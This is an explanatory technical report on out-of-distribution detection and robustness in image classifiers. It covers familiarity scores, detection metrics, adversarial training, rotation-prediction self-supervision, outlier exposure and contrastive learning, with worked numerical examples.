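# Uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution detection as a route to more robust classifiers

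## Unfamiliar inputs, adversarial inputs and how detection is measured

An image classifier is a program, today usually a deep neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Uncertainty estimation gives each of its answers a score for how far to trust it. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the narrower task of recognizing inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Developers mostly train and test classifiers on data from a single source, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption. This assumption fails once the network receives images from a camera or scanner that can capture anything put in front of it. Researchers have studied the problem under several names, including novelty detection and open-set recognition, and the methods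 in these fields are often more alike than their test procedures.

Much of this research is motivated by the hope that a score that picks out strange inputs might also make a classifier more robust, meaning harder to push into error. Judging whether it does requires distinguishing several kinds of strange input and two different uses of the score.

### One classifier, three pictures

Suppose a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, receives three pictures. The first is an ordinary photograph of a horse. The second shows an apple, which belongs to none of the ten classes. The third is the same horse photograph after someone has changed its pixel values by amounts too small to notice, chosen to make the network classify it as a frog.

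For each picture the network computes one raw number per class, the logit of that class. A function named softmax then turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class probabilities are all positive and add up to 1, and the classifier picks the class with the largest. There is no probability for "none of these", so the classifier assigns the apple to one of the ten classes, just as it does the horse.

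A classifier with ten classes could respond to a picture of an apple, which belongs to none of them, by giving each class a probability of about 10%, but it often doesn't. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes this to the exponential in softmax, which turns a modest lead among the logits into a large lead in probability. With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, softmax gives 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. When the paper's classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise, it assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Softmax divides all the probability among the listed classes, with no share for the possibility that the picture belongs to none of them.

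### Unfamiliar, damaged and adversarial inputs

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data, and an OOD input comes from another. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports finding no formal definition in earlier work and proposes one that applies to whole distributions. A distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution if, for any share short of 100%, some region holds at least that share of it and practically none of the reference. In practice, benchmark designers use a simpler test, which is whether the picture's true class is on the classifier's list. By that test, a blurry photograph of a dog is in-distribution for a classifier with a dog class, however unlike the training photographs it looks.

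Some OOD inputs are much harder to detect than others. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs differ from it plainly. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two other collections of everyday objects, as near-OOD data, after removing 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures that overlapped with CIFAR. Their far-OOD data consist of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. The boundary between the two groups is not fixed. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier release of the same benchmark, drew it by content, so that near-OOD data contain only new classes and far-OOD data also have a visibly different style. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the later release instead sorted the test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Worse detection on ImageNet's near-OOD data is therefore expected.

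The altered horse, by contrast, is an adversarial example, meaning an input x + δ that the classifier gets wrong, where x is an ordinary input and the change δ stays within a size limit ε. In the best-known case, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a network classifies a panda as a gibbon after a change no viewer would notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used arithmetic to explain how such a small change can have a large effect. If a unit multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the products, shifting every input number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so with weights of size 0.01 and ε at 0.007, the sum grows by about 10.5.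 If the signs of the shifts were random, their effects would mostly cancel, and the sum would typically change by about 0.03.

Withstanding random noise is weak evidence that a classifier will withstand an attack of the same size, and vice versa. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier work proving that a network can withstand random noise and remain open to attack. Random noise is a common corruption, a category that covers unintentional damage to images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) assembled 15 types of corruption (forms of noise, blur, weather and digital damage) at five levels of severity each. They define corruption robustness as the classifier's average accuracy over such damage. Adversarial robustness instead concerns the worst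 case, the most harmful change within a set limit, which an attacker tailors to the particular classifier.

| Input to a CIFAR-10 classifier | Is the true class on the list? | What one would want |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a horse | Yes | The answer "horse" |
| Photograph of an apple (near-OOD) | No | A refusal |
| House number (far-OOD) | No | A refusal |
| Horse in fog (common corruption) | Yes | "Horse", or a refusal if the fog hides it |
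| Horse with tailored pixel changes (adversarial example) | Yes | "Horse", or failing that a refusal |

Refusing is the only good outcome for the apple, because it has no correct answer, whereas a better classifier would label the adversarial horse correctly.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input itself. For example, a 32 by 32 pixel photograph of a small furry animal at dusk might fit "cat" and "dog" equally well, and more training photographs would not help because the picture does not contain the answer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data. A photograph of an apple causes this kind of uncertainty, even if the picture is clear, when the network has learned nothing relevant to apples.

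Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, define aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty using an ideal classifier, one that has learned the true probabilities exactly. Even that classifier would make mistakes, since two inputs with identical features can belong to different classes. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty the ideal classifier would still have, and epistemic uncertainty is the gap between the ideal classifier and the trained one. Detavernier and De Bock note that nobody knows the true probabilities, so aleatoric uncertainty has to be estimated from the trained classifier's own, probably mistaken, probabilities, and that epistemic uncertainty is even harder to estimate.

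*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023), a study of ship recognition, illustrates the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with a plot of five clusters of points. Aleatoric uncertainty is high in the gaps between clusters, where a point could belong to either of two classes. Epistemic uncertainty is high far from all the clusters. An adversarial example has no obvious place on this plot, because a human finds nothing ambiguous in the altered horse and its pixels are almost identical to those of a familiar picture.

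### Familiarity scores

An OOD detector needs a familiarity score, a number that should be higher for in-distribution inputs. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel:

MSP(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) can drop because a familiar picture is ambiguous or because the picture is unfamiliar, so a low value alone does not identify the cause. Hendrycks and Gimpel used it to flag both likely mistakes and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

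MSP also throws something away. Add 10 to every logit in the earlier example, so that 4, 1 and 0 become 14, 11 and 10, and the probabilities stay exactly as they were. The overall level of the logits has dropped out, and that level may be informative, since familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, therefore proposed the energy,

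E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

with −E(x) as the familiarity score. In the example it rises from 4.07 to 14.07 while the MSP stays at 93.6%. The two are closely related: the logarithm of the MSP equals the largest logit plus E(x). Because the largest logit tends to be higher for familiar inputs and E(x) lower, the two terms pull against each other, and Liu and colleagues argue that this blunts the MSP as a detector. They show a real pair of pictures to make the point. A CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number received top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, hardly a difference one could use, while their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

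Energy is not a better score for every network, though. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared MSP, energy and the maximum logit on several standard image networks. MSP did best on ResNet-50d, energy on MobileNetV3 and the maximum logit on Swin Transformer, so anyone choosing a score for a new classifier has to test them on that classifier.

Other scores ignore the logits and look one step earlier. The part of a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers is the encoder, and the list is the picture's representation, written h below. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far h lies from the centre of the training representations, scaled by how much they vary in each direction, so that a deviation counts for more where the training data hardly vary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution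 Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute one centre μᵢ for each class and a single covariance matrix C for all classes together, and take the distance to the closest class:

M(x) = −minᵢ (h − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μᵢ)

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a threshold that kept 95% of it, the Mahalanobis score on its own detected 55% of house-number images, compared with 32% for MSP. Reaching 96% required making a small change to each input before scoring it and combining the scores from several layers of the network, with weights fitted on validation examples.

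The formula suits representations that form a bell-shaped cloud around each centre. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test for that shape, and the representations failed it. Their own score makes no assumption about shape. It rescales every representation to length 1, giving u, and takes the distance to the k-th nearest training representation u₍ₖ₎:

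N(x) = −‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖

The threshold was set to keep 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures. On average across five OOD collections, MSP let through 58% of the OOD pictures, energy and Mahalanobis distance 38% each, and the nearest-neighbour score, with k set to 50, 29%. Results for Mahalanobis distance varied widely between collections. It let through only 9% of the house numbers but 84% of the scenery pictures, compared with 62% of the scenery pictures for MSP.

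A distance between representations can only be as informative as the encoder that produces them. Training a network only to separate ten classes does little to make it encode the other features that would mark an apple as odd. Self-supervised learning is meant to address this by training the network on tasks whose answers come from the data itself rather than from human labels, such as filling in a hidden part of a picture or identifying how a picture was transformed. To do well, the network has to learn how such pictures are structured, and the hope is that its representations then place unlike pictures further apart. Contrastive learning, the most important variety for detection, pulls together the representations of altered copies of one picture and pushes apart those of different pictures. When Sun and colleagues kept their score but switched to an encoder trained with a contrastive method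 that does use labels, the share of OOD pictures accepted as in-distribution fell from 29% to 11%. This gain was larger than any they got from changing the score alone, apart from the gain from replacing MSP.

### Measuring a detector

A score becomes a detector when someone picks a threshold and treats every input on one side of it as unfamiliar. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses a typical procedure to set the threshold for nearest-neighbour distance. The user chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, say 5%. The program then computes the distance for every item in the reference data and sets the threshold at the distance that 5% of them exceed. This procedure needs no OOD examples, which is useful because nobody can list in advance everything a camera might meet. Because it uses none, however, it can't estimate how many unfamiliar inputs the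 detector will miss.

To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random in-distribution input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Only the order of the scores matters, so MSP can still be a serviceable detector when it is useless as a probability. The digit classifier that gave random noise an average probability of 91% still reached an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually scored even higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel also report an AUROC of only 61%, close to guessing, when they trained a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper text and tested it on weblogs, which are similar in style.

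AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no one would use. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, objects that a deployed detector runs at one threshold, and its false alarms at that threshold have consequences. The second common measure, FPR95, therefore uses a single threshold. It is the error rate on one group of inputs when the threshold handles 95% of the other group correctly. Lower is better, and a detector that guesses at random scores about 95%.

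Papers differ on which group they count as positive when they report FPR95, so the reader has to check every time. In the first convention, the threshold keeps 95% of familiar inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that get through. Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues use this definition. In the second, the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that set off a false alarm. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) defines it that way. Becktor and colleagues complain that studies cite one another's figures and swap the two definitions without explanation. The OpenOOD benchmark also switched definitions. Yang and colleagues count familiar inputs as the positive group, while Zhang and colleagues, a year later, count OOD inputs.

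FPR95 can change greatly depending on whether familiar or OOD inputs count as the positive class. Suppose a detector scores four fifths of OOD inputs far below any familiar input, while the scores of the remaining fifth are distributed like those of familiar inputs. A threshold that keeps 95% of familiar inputs lets through 19% of OOD inputs. Catching 95% of OOD inputs requires a higher threshold, which rejects three quarters of that remaining fifth and therefore three quarters of all familiar inputs. The detector's FPR95 is thus 19% if familiar inputs are the positive class and 75% if OOD inputs are. Its AUROC is 90% under either convention, since swapping the classes leaves that measure unchanged.

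AUROC and FPR95 also don't always improve together. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on a CIFAR-10 classifier and tested it on images of textures, FPR95 improved from 59% to 53%, but AUROC worsened from 88.5% to 85.2%. Researchers who report only one of the two can choose the one that makes their method look better.

Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are, which may matter more to anyone running a detector than anything above. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 20% of unfamiliar ones, a respectable result in most of the experiments described so far. It rejects 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs and 80 of the 100 unfamiliar ones. A person reviewing these 575 rejections would find that only about 14% were unfamiliar. The detector still reduces the share of unfamiliar inputs reaching the classifier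 from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 470. Whether that justifies rejecting 495 familiar inputs depends on how harmful a needless rejection is compared with a classification error.

Test sets rarely have this ratio of OOD to familiar inputs. *Outlier Exposure* used one OOD input for every five familiar ones, and at that ratio about 76% of the same guard's rejections would be correct. Some papers therefore add the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which does depend on the ratio, but it helps only if the ratio in the test set resembles the one in use.

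### Rejecting inputs and improving the classifier

A system can use a familiarity signal as a guard, leaving the classifier unchanged and withholding its answer when the score falls below the threshold. Letting a classifier decline to answer when its uncertainty is high is called selective classification. Another approach builds the signal into training, for instance by having the network learn a self-supervised task alongside its classes, in the hope that the classifier itself becomes harder to fool. The system then wouldn't need to reject the altered image of a horse, because the network should still label it "horse".

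Testing the second kind of claim requires an attack, and the standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the most common attack in work that treats OOD and adversarial inputs together. PGD usually starts from a random point within distance ε of the original picture. It computes how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, takes a small step in that direction, and moves the result back within ε if the step went too far. After many such steps it has often found a picture that the classifier gets wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under a stated attack, and it means little without the name of the attack and the value of ε.

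The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. As a formula, it looks for network weights θ that minimise the average of

max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all changes δ of size at most ε

where L is the training error on input x with true class y. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues already had a large effect. On handwritten digits their network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples made with a one-step attack, and adversarial training brought that down to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

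An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the whole defence, including any detector. Against a classifier with a detector, it searches for a picture that gets both the wrong class and a high familiarity score, following the gradients of the classifier's error and of the score. A test that attacks only the classifier and then checks whether the detector flags the result is much easier to pass. Karunanayake and colleagues point out that an attacker can also target the detector alone, altering a picture of an unfamiliar object, such as an apple, so that the detector scores it as familiar.

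Success at one of the two uses does not show success at the other, as early results illustrate. The full method of Lee and colleagues detected 95.8% of the adversarial examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong attack, while keeping 95% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures. But the classifier behind the guard was no more robust than before, and the attack had targeted only the classifier, not the guard. Goodfellow and colleagues made the classifier much harder to fool, but when their adversarially trained network misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence was 81.4%. A guard based on MSP would have had trouble detecting many of those errors. The formula for adversarial training also has no term for classes missing from the list, so there is no reason to expect such a network to reject the apple.

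## Training experiments that add rotation prediction

In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers to predict how a picture had been rotated as well as its class. These classifiers withstood attacks and image damage better than ordinary ones, and were also better at OOD detection. The claim that self-supervised learning improves both robustness and uncertainty estimates largely goes back to this paper, though the detection method has a predecessor from 2018.

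### Predicting transformations to detect anomalies

Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, studied a setting with no classes to tell apart. The developer has pictures of one kind of thing, say dogs, and wants to flag everything else. Golan and El-Yaniv made their own labels. They applied 72 transformations to every training picture, each a combination of mirroring, shifting and rotating, and trained a network to identify which of the 72 had produced a given picture. To score a new picture, they transform it in all 72 ways and check how well the network identifies each one. The simpler of their two scores is the average probability of the right answer,

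S(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ qⱼ(Tⱼ(x))

where T₁ to Tₖ are the transformations and qⱼ is the probability that the network gives to transformation j. A network that has seen only dogs should recognize an upside-down dog easily and an upside-down truck less reliably.

The method reached a mean AUROC of 86.0%, compared with 64.8% for the best older method, when one CIFAR-10 class was treated as familiar and the other nine as anomalies. On larger photographs of cats and dogs, it reached 88.8%, while the older methods did barely better than guessing.

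The method fails when a transformation leaves no visible trace, as Golan and El-Yaniv showed with handwritten digits. They trained a network on 8s to distinguish originals from mirror images, which is nearly impossible because a mirrored 8 still looks like an 8. With 3s as the anomalies, AUROC was only 64.6%. It rose to 95.7% when they trained on 3s and used 8s as the anomalies. Training on 8s with a 7-pixel shift instead of mirroring gave 91.9%. The same weakness may explain why the detector trained on CIFAR-10 airplanes reached only 74.7%, since an airplane in the sky can look natural at many angles.

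Golan and El-Yaniv also changed a picture of a 0 step by step to raise the score it received from a detector trained on 3s. After 200 steps the 0 resembled a 3, which suggests that the network had learned something about the shape of a 3. They did not limit the size of the change, so the experiment does not show whether an attacker could raise the score with changes too small to see.

In a side experiment, they trained one network to predict both the class and the transformation, and used the transformation output to detect OOD inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and shrunken Tiny ImageNet pictures as the OOD data, AUROC was 95.7%, compared with 92.1% for ODIN, a refinement of MSP. This test was probably too easy. Zhang and colleagues later left this version of Tiny ImageNet out of their benchmark because obvious artefacts in its pictures make detection trivial.

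### A second output for the classifier

For their classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues used only four transformations, rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis had introduced this task in 2018 as a way to learn from pictures without labels. Hendrycks and colleagues attached a second output layer to the representation from which the classifier computes its class probabilities. This layer gives four probabilities, one for each angle. The training loss adds the errors of the two outputs:

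L(x) = L_class(x) + 0.5 · L_rot(x)

L_rot(x) = −¼ Σᵣ log q(r | x rotated by r)

Here q is the probability that the second output assigns to the true angle r. The rotation loss is 0 if the network always gives the true angle a probability of 100%, and log 4, about 1.39, if it always gives each angle 25%. Because training on both losses adjusts the shared encoder, the rotation task can change how the network represents pictures and therefore how it classifies them.

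The paper uses a zebra to explain why predicting rotation might help. A network can often identify a zebra from its stripes, but it needs the animal's shape to tell whether the zebra is upside down. A classifier that relies partly on shape should work better when something disturbs the texture.

### Robust accuracy and corrupted images

To test robustness to attack, Hendrycks and colleagues combined the rotation task with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They made each training example with ten steps of PGD and computed both the classification loss and the rotation loss on it. The perturbation limit was ε = 8/255, which lets an attacker shift each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

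An ordinary classifier scored 94.8% on unaltered pictures and 0% under attack. Standard adversarial training gave 84.2% and 44.8%. Adding the rotation task gave 83.5% and 50.4%, so robust accuracy rose by 5.6 points while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 0.7 points. Lengthening the attack from 20 to 100 steps made no difference. An attack that doesn't use gradients did no more damage to the network trained with rotation than to the one trained with standard adversarial training. This is some evidence that the improvement wasn't merely due to gradients that PGD couldn't use effectively.

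Rotation prediction helped less when the starting point was stronger. Adding it to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with a modified loss, raised robust accuracy by only 1.22 points. The resulting network's robust accuracy was 7.79 points higher than that of standard adversarial training, so TRADES alone accounts for roughly 6.6 of those points, more than rotation prediction added on its own.

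This improvement comes from the additional training task, not from acting on an uncertainty signal. When classifying an attacked picture, the classifier uses only its class output and rejects no inputs. One of the paper's experiments supports this reading. In the main version, the PGD attack used during training targeted both outputs. Results were similar when it targeted only the class output, so the rotation loss itself seems to be responsible. The study doesn't report whether the rotation output can recognize adversarial examples, or what happens when an attacker targets both outputs at test time. Its figures also depend on the attacks available in 2019, and later researchers tested self-supervised training with stronger ones.

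Without any adversarial training, the rotation task raised average accuracy across 19 types of image corruption from 72.3% to 76.9%. Accuracy on clean images rose only from 94.7% to 95.5%, so testing on clean images alone would have missed most of the benefit. The largest gains were 11.6 points on Gaussian noise and 11.4 on glass blur. Both corruptions destroy fine texture, which fits the zebra argument. JPEG compression was the only corruption on which accuracy fell, and the drop was slight.

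A natural suspicion is that the network simply benefited from seeing rotated pictures. The researchers checked this by adding rotated pictures to ordinary training with their usual class labels, and accuracy on corrupted images fell to 63.7%. With the usual labels, the network has to give the same answer whatever the angle, which rewards it for discarding information about orientation. Predicting the angle rewards it for keeping that information. (Some later contrastive detectors likewise treat a rotated copy as a different picture.)

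Rotation prediction also reduced the harm from wrong labels in the training data. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the average error across eleven levels of label noise from 27.4% to 21.8%.

### The rotation score

For OOD detection, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with the extra output but without adversarial examples. Their familiarity score uses both outputs. The first term measures how far the class probabilities are from being equal, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution. For n classes,

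K(x) = −log n − (1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ

This is 0 when all classes are equally probable and grows as the prediction concentrates on one class. It should therefore be larger for familiar pictures, as *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) also argues. The second term is the rotation loss, which should be larger for unfamiliar ones. A familiarity score thus has to subtract it:

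F(x) = K(x) − L_rot(x)

The 2019 paper prints a plus sign between the two terms. This report uses a minus sign, which follows from the terms' definitions. To see why the sign matters, suppose a classifier with three classes (horse, cat and truck) receives a photograph of a horse and one of an apple.

| | Horse | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 98%, 1%, 1% | 80%, 10%, 10% |
| K | 1.98 | 0.51 |
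| Probability given to the true angle, for each of the four rotations | 95%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 40%, 30%, 25%, 20% |
| L_rot | 0.09 | 1.28 |
| F = K − L_rot | 1.89 | −0.77 |

With the minus sign, the horse scores as far more familiar than the apple. Adding the terms gives 2.07 for the horse and 1.79 for the apple. Since the paper treats high values as anomalous, the detector would then flag the horse first. The paper's good results would be hard to explain if the terms had worked against each other, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

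The rotation term matters most when the class output is confidently wrong. If the classifier gave the apple the same 98% as the horse, MSP and K could not separate the two pictures, but F would still be 0.70 for the apple and 1.89 for the horse.

### Detection results on CIFAR-10

Hendrycks and colleagues compared this score with the MSP of an ordinary classifier on eight kinds of OOD input, averaging results over five training runs. Their FPR95 is the rate of false alarms on in-distribution images.

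| OOD inputs | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, rotation | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.3% | 99.0% | 8.1% | 1.2% |
| Textures | 87.9% | 97.4% | 45.4% | 8.9% |
| House numbers | 91.9% | 98.9% | 25.7% | 2.7% |
| Scenery (Places365) | 87.7% | 92.2% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2% | 90.9% | 45.9% | 44.9% |
| Mean of all eight | 91.4% | 96.2% | 28.7% | 16.0% |

The mean makes the results look better than they are, because three of the eight outlier datasets are artificial noise or blobs and only CIFAR-100 is near-OOD. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose by 3.7 points, but FPR95 hardly changed. A detector set to catch 95% of CIFAR-100 images would still reject 44.9% of in-distribution images, which few applications could accept. According to the abstract, self-supervision "greatly benefits" detection of difficult, near-distribution outliers, but that description fits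 the one-class tests below much better than this one.

The comparison also changes both the training and the score, so it doesn't show which one helped. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) tests the training more cleanly. It left out one CIFAR-10 class at a time, trained classifiers on the other nine with and without rotation prediction, and scored both with MSP and ODIN, ignoring the rotation output. The classifiers trained with rotation prediction detected the left-out class better and also generalized better on the classes they knew. At least part of the benefit therefore seems to come from a better representation.

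### One-class tests and outlier exposure

In the one-class setting of Golan and El-Yaniv, Hendrycks and colleagues compared self-supervision with outlier exposure, a method from the 2018 paper of that name. Outlier exposure trains a network on a large, varied collection of other images as examples of anomalies, in the hope that it will also detect kinds it hasn't seen. Classifiers are usually trained to give these images equal probabilities for all classes. In the one-class case, the researchers instead trained a network to separate the familiar class from the outliers.

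The self-supervised detector predicted rotations together with vertical and horizontal shifts of 0 or 8 pixels in either direction, which makes 36 versions of each picture. It then added up the probabilities it gave to the correct answers. The paper calls this sum an anomaly score, even though it is higher for familiar pictures.

On CIFAR-10, the self-supervised detector reached a mean AUROC of 90.1%, against 87.3% for outlier exposure. This is surprising because outlier exposure should have benefited from its choice of outliers, which came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, with the CIFAR pictures removed. Outlier exposure did better on airplanes, by 87.6% to 77.5%, and slightly better on frogs. Combining the two methods raised the mean to 95.6% and the airplane score to 90.4%, so they evidently complement each other.

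The improvement over earlier transformation prediction is less certain. Golan and El-Yaniv reported 86.0% for their method, but it scored 82.3% when the researchers ran it themselves. The gain is about 4 points over the first figure and 8 over the second.

Hendrycks and colleagues then moved to larger pictures, training a separate detector for each of 30 ImageNet classes and using the other 29 as anomalies. Outlier exposure averaged only 56.1%, close to guessing, while the self-supervised detector reached 85.7%. Much of that gap comes from additions to the self-supervised system. Rotation prediction alone scored 65.3%. Predicting shifts as well raised the score to 77.9%, and adding self-attention, a component that lets the network compare distant parts of a picture, raised it to 84.8%. Predicting whether the picture had been resized added the last 0.9 points. The paper reports no outlier-exposure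 detector with self-attention, so the fairest comparison is probably 65.3% or 77.9% against 56.1%, which still clearly favors self-supervision.

These one-class detectors have no classification accuracy to preserve. Their results show that predicting transformations can provide a good familiarity signal when the familiar data are narrow, but they do not establish that this holds for a classifier with hundreds of classes. Variety caused problems even within a single class. When Golan and El-Yaniv used broad groups from CIFAR-100 as the familiar class, their detector scored 58.0% on invertebrates other than insects, below the 65.0% of a much older method.

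The best set of transformations is also unsettled. Golan and El-Yaniv dropped blurring and sharpening after finding that they made detection worse. *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reintroduced both in a detector with seven transformations, which also include noise and colour distortion.

### Retests with more classes

Zhang and colleagues retested rotation prediction and outlier exposure on four benchmarks. Their near-OOD AUROC results show how much each method's benefit depends on the in-distribution data. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

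| Familiar data | MSP | Rotation prediction | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 76.4% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 81.6% | 84.8% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.0% | 76.5% | not tested |

The CIFAR-10 result of the 2019 study holds up in this retest. With 100 or 200 classes, however, rotation prediction did worse than plain MSP on near-OOD images, and with 1,000 it made almost no difference. On ImageNet's far-OOD images, it scored 90.0%, against 85.2% for MSP.

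Zhang and colleagues found that outlier exposure did better than MSP on near-OOD pictures in every benchmark where they tested it, though only slightly better on ImageNet-200. They made sure that the training and test outliers shared no classes, which earlier comparisons often did not do. But for the CIFAR benchmarks, the training outliers and the Tiny ImageNet test pictures both came from ImageNet, so some of the gain may be due to their similar style. With ImageNet-200 as the familiar data, outlier exposure did slightly worse than MSP on far-OOD pictures, at 89.0% against 90.1%.

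Hendrycks, first author of the 2019 study, also tested rotation prediction on a larger scale with Zhao and colleagues in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*. On ImageNet-O, a collection of difficult pictures from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a standard network using MSP and a network with a rotation output both reached an AUPR of 16.2%. Both also classified 2.17% of ImageNet-A correctly, a set of unaltered photographs that ordinary classifiers usually get wrong. Identical results on both tests are odd for two different networks, so the experiment would be worth repeating. The comparison omits outlier exposure because the method's inventors had been unable to make it work on full-size ImageNet pictures with all 1,000 classes.

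## Benchmark experiments with contrastive detectors

Contrastive learning trains a network to match two altered copies of one picture among thousands of copies of other pictures, which requires much more detail than telling four rotation angles apart. In 2020 and 2021, several groups built OOD detectors on this kind of training, and they clearly beat rotation prediction in standard tests. These tests only measured how well the familiarity score screens out unfamiliar pictures, and they didn't include pictures altered to deceive it.

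### The SimCLR loss

Most of these detectors start from SimCLR, a method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, developed for learning from unlabelled pictures. The program takes a batch of N pictures and makes two altered copies of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. An encoder turns each of the 2N copies into a representation h, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns h into a shorter list of numbers z. The loss compares these lists by cosine similarity,

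sim(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For copies i and j of the same picture, the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where k runs over every copy in the batch except i itself. The numerator grows as the two matching copies become more similar. The denominator adds up the same quantity for all 2N − 1 candidates, so it also grows when copy i resembles copies of other pictures. The fraction is a softmax over the candidates and can be read as the probability of picking the right match. The temperature τ controls how much a difference in similarity counts. Training averages the loss over all matching pairs, in both orders.

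An example batch has two pictures, a horse and a truck, and τ = 0.5. There are four copies, and the first copy of the horse has three candidates.

| Candidate | Cosine similarity | exp(similarity/τ) | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy of the horse | 0.8 | 4.95 | 72% |
| First copy of the truck | 0.1 | 1.22 | 18% |
| Second copy of the truck | −0.2 | 0.67 | 10% |

The loss is −log 0.72, or 0.32. If all three similarities were equal, it would be log 3, about 1.10. At a temperature of 0.1, the same similarities would give the right match a share of 99.9%, leaving almost nothing to learn from this batch. The shares also determine how hard the loss pushes and pulls. It pushes the horse away from the first copy of the truck almost twice as hard as from the second, and its pull on the matching copy weakens as that copy's share approaches 100%. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive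 Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) derives a similar loss from supervised learning but leaves the matching copy out of the denominator, so the pull would not weaken.

Real batches are much larger. Chen and colleagues used up to 8,192 pictures, which gives each matching pair 16,382 negatives (copies of other pictures). They found that the choice of alterations matters a lot. Two crops of one picture usually have similar colours, so a network could match them by colour alone without learning anything about shape. Distorting the colours prevents this.

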